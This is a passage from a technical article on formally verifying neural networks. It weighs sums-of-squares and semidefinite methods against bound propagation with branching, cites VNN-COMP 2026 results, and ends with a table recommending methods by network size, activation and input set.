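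The main argument against sums of squares is the amount of computation they require. Chiu and colleagues consider semidefinite methods impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and GPUs. Solvers can also stall on deep networks. Branching would multiply the computation because each case needs its own semidefinite program, whereas bound propagation can process many cases together on a GPU.

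Supporters of sums of squares can reply that branching grows exponentially in the worst case, and this growth also appears in practice. In the organisers' tests for one *VNN-COMP 2026* benchmark, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties within 1,000 seconds each, although the image classifiers had been trained to be easy to certify. These failures used more than 830 hours, and on one network the failure rate was 14%. Sums of squares might not do better on these instances, because the networks are convolutional, the input sets are boxes, and a fixed-order program that finishes on time may still be inconclusive.

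Four tools solved all 100 instances in a benchmark built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so the worst case did not appear there. Modern satisfiability solvers usually solve formulas of this size easily, so this result is only weak evidence that the tools could handle larger ones.

Floating-point errors affect both approaches. A tool can win a competition without producing a formally checked proof, and in 2026 eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Exact certificates remove this risk. Bound propagation can in principle supply them too, because each case ends with a combination of linear inequalities, but the proof must cover every case. The organisers list proofs of safety as a long-term requirement for future competitions.

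### Choosing a method

The table combines these results with the experiments described earlier. The size limits are approximate because the experiments used different machines and networks.

| Network size | Activation | Allowed inputs | Accuracy needed | First method to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands to millions of parameters | ReLU | Box | A verdict | Bound propagation, then branching |
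| A few hundred neurons, up to about 10 inputs | ReLU | Box or region with flat sides | Exact | Branching or mixed-integer programming |
| Up to about 1,000 neurons | ReLU | Euclidean ball | A close bound | Order-1 semidefinite program with a low-rank solver |
| Thousands to tens of thousands of neurons | ReLU | Euclidean ball | A verdict | SDP-CROWN |
| Any size for which a Lipschitz bound is available | ReLU, trained for a small Lipschitz constant | Euclidean ball | A fast verdict on many images | Lipschitz bound |
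| Up to about 1,000 neurons | Sign (binary network) | Box | A verdict | Mixed-integer programming |
| Up to about 1,000 neurons | Sign (binary network) | Euclidean ball | A verdict | Order 1 with added products |
| Up to about 30 variables in each block | ReLU or polynomial | Any polynomial constraints | A close bound | Order 2, split into blocks |
| Small to medium | Sigmoid, tanh or attention | Box | A verdict | Bound propagation with branching |
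| Small controller with a few state variables | ReLU or polynomial | All future states, with polynomial dynamics | A proof of stability, with no Lyapunov function given | Sums of squares |
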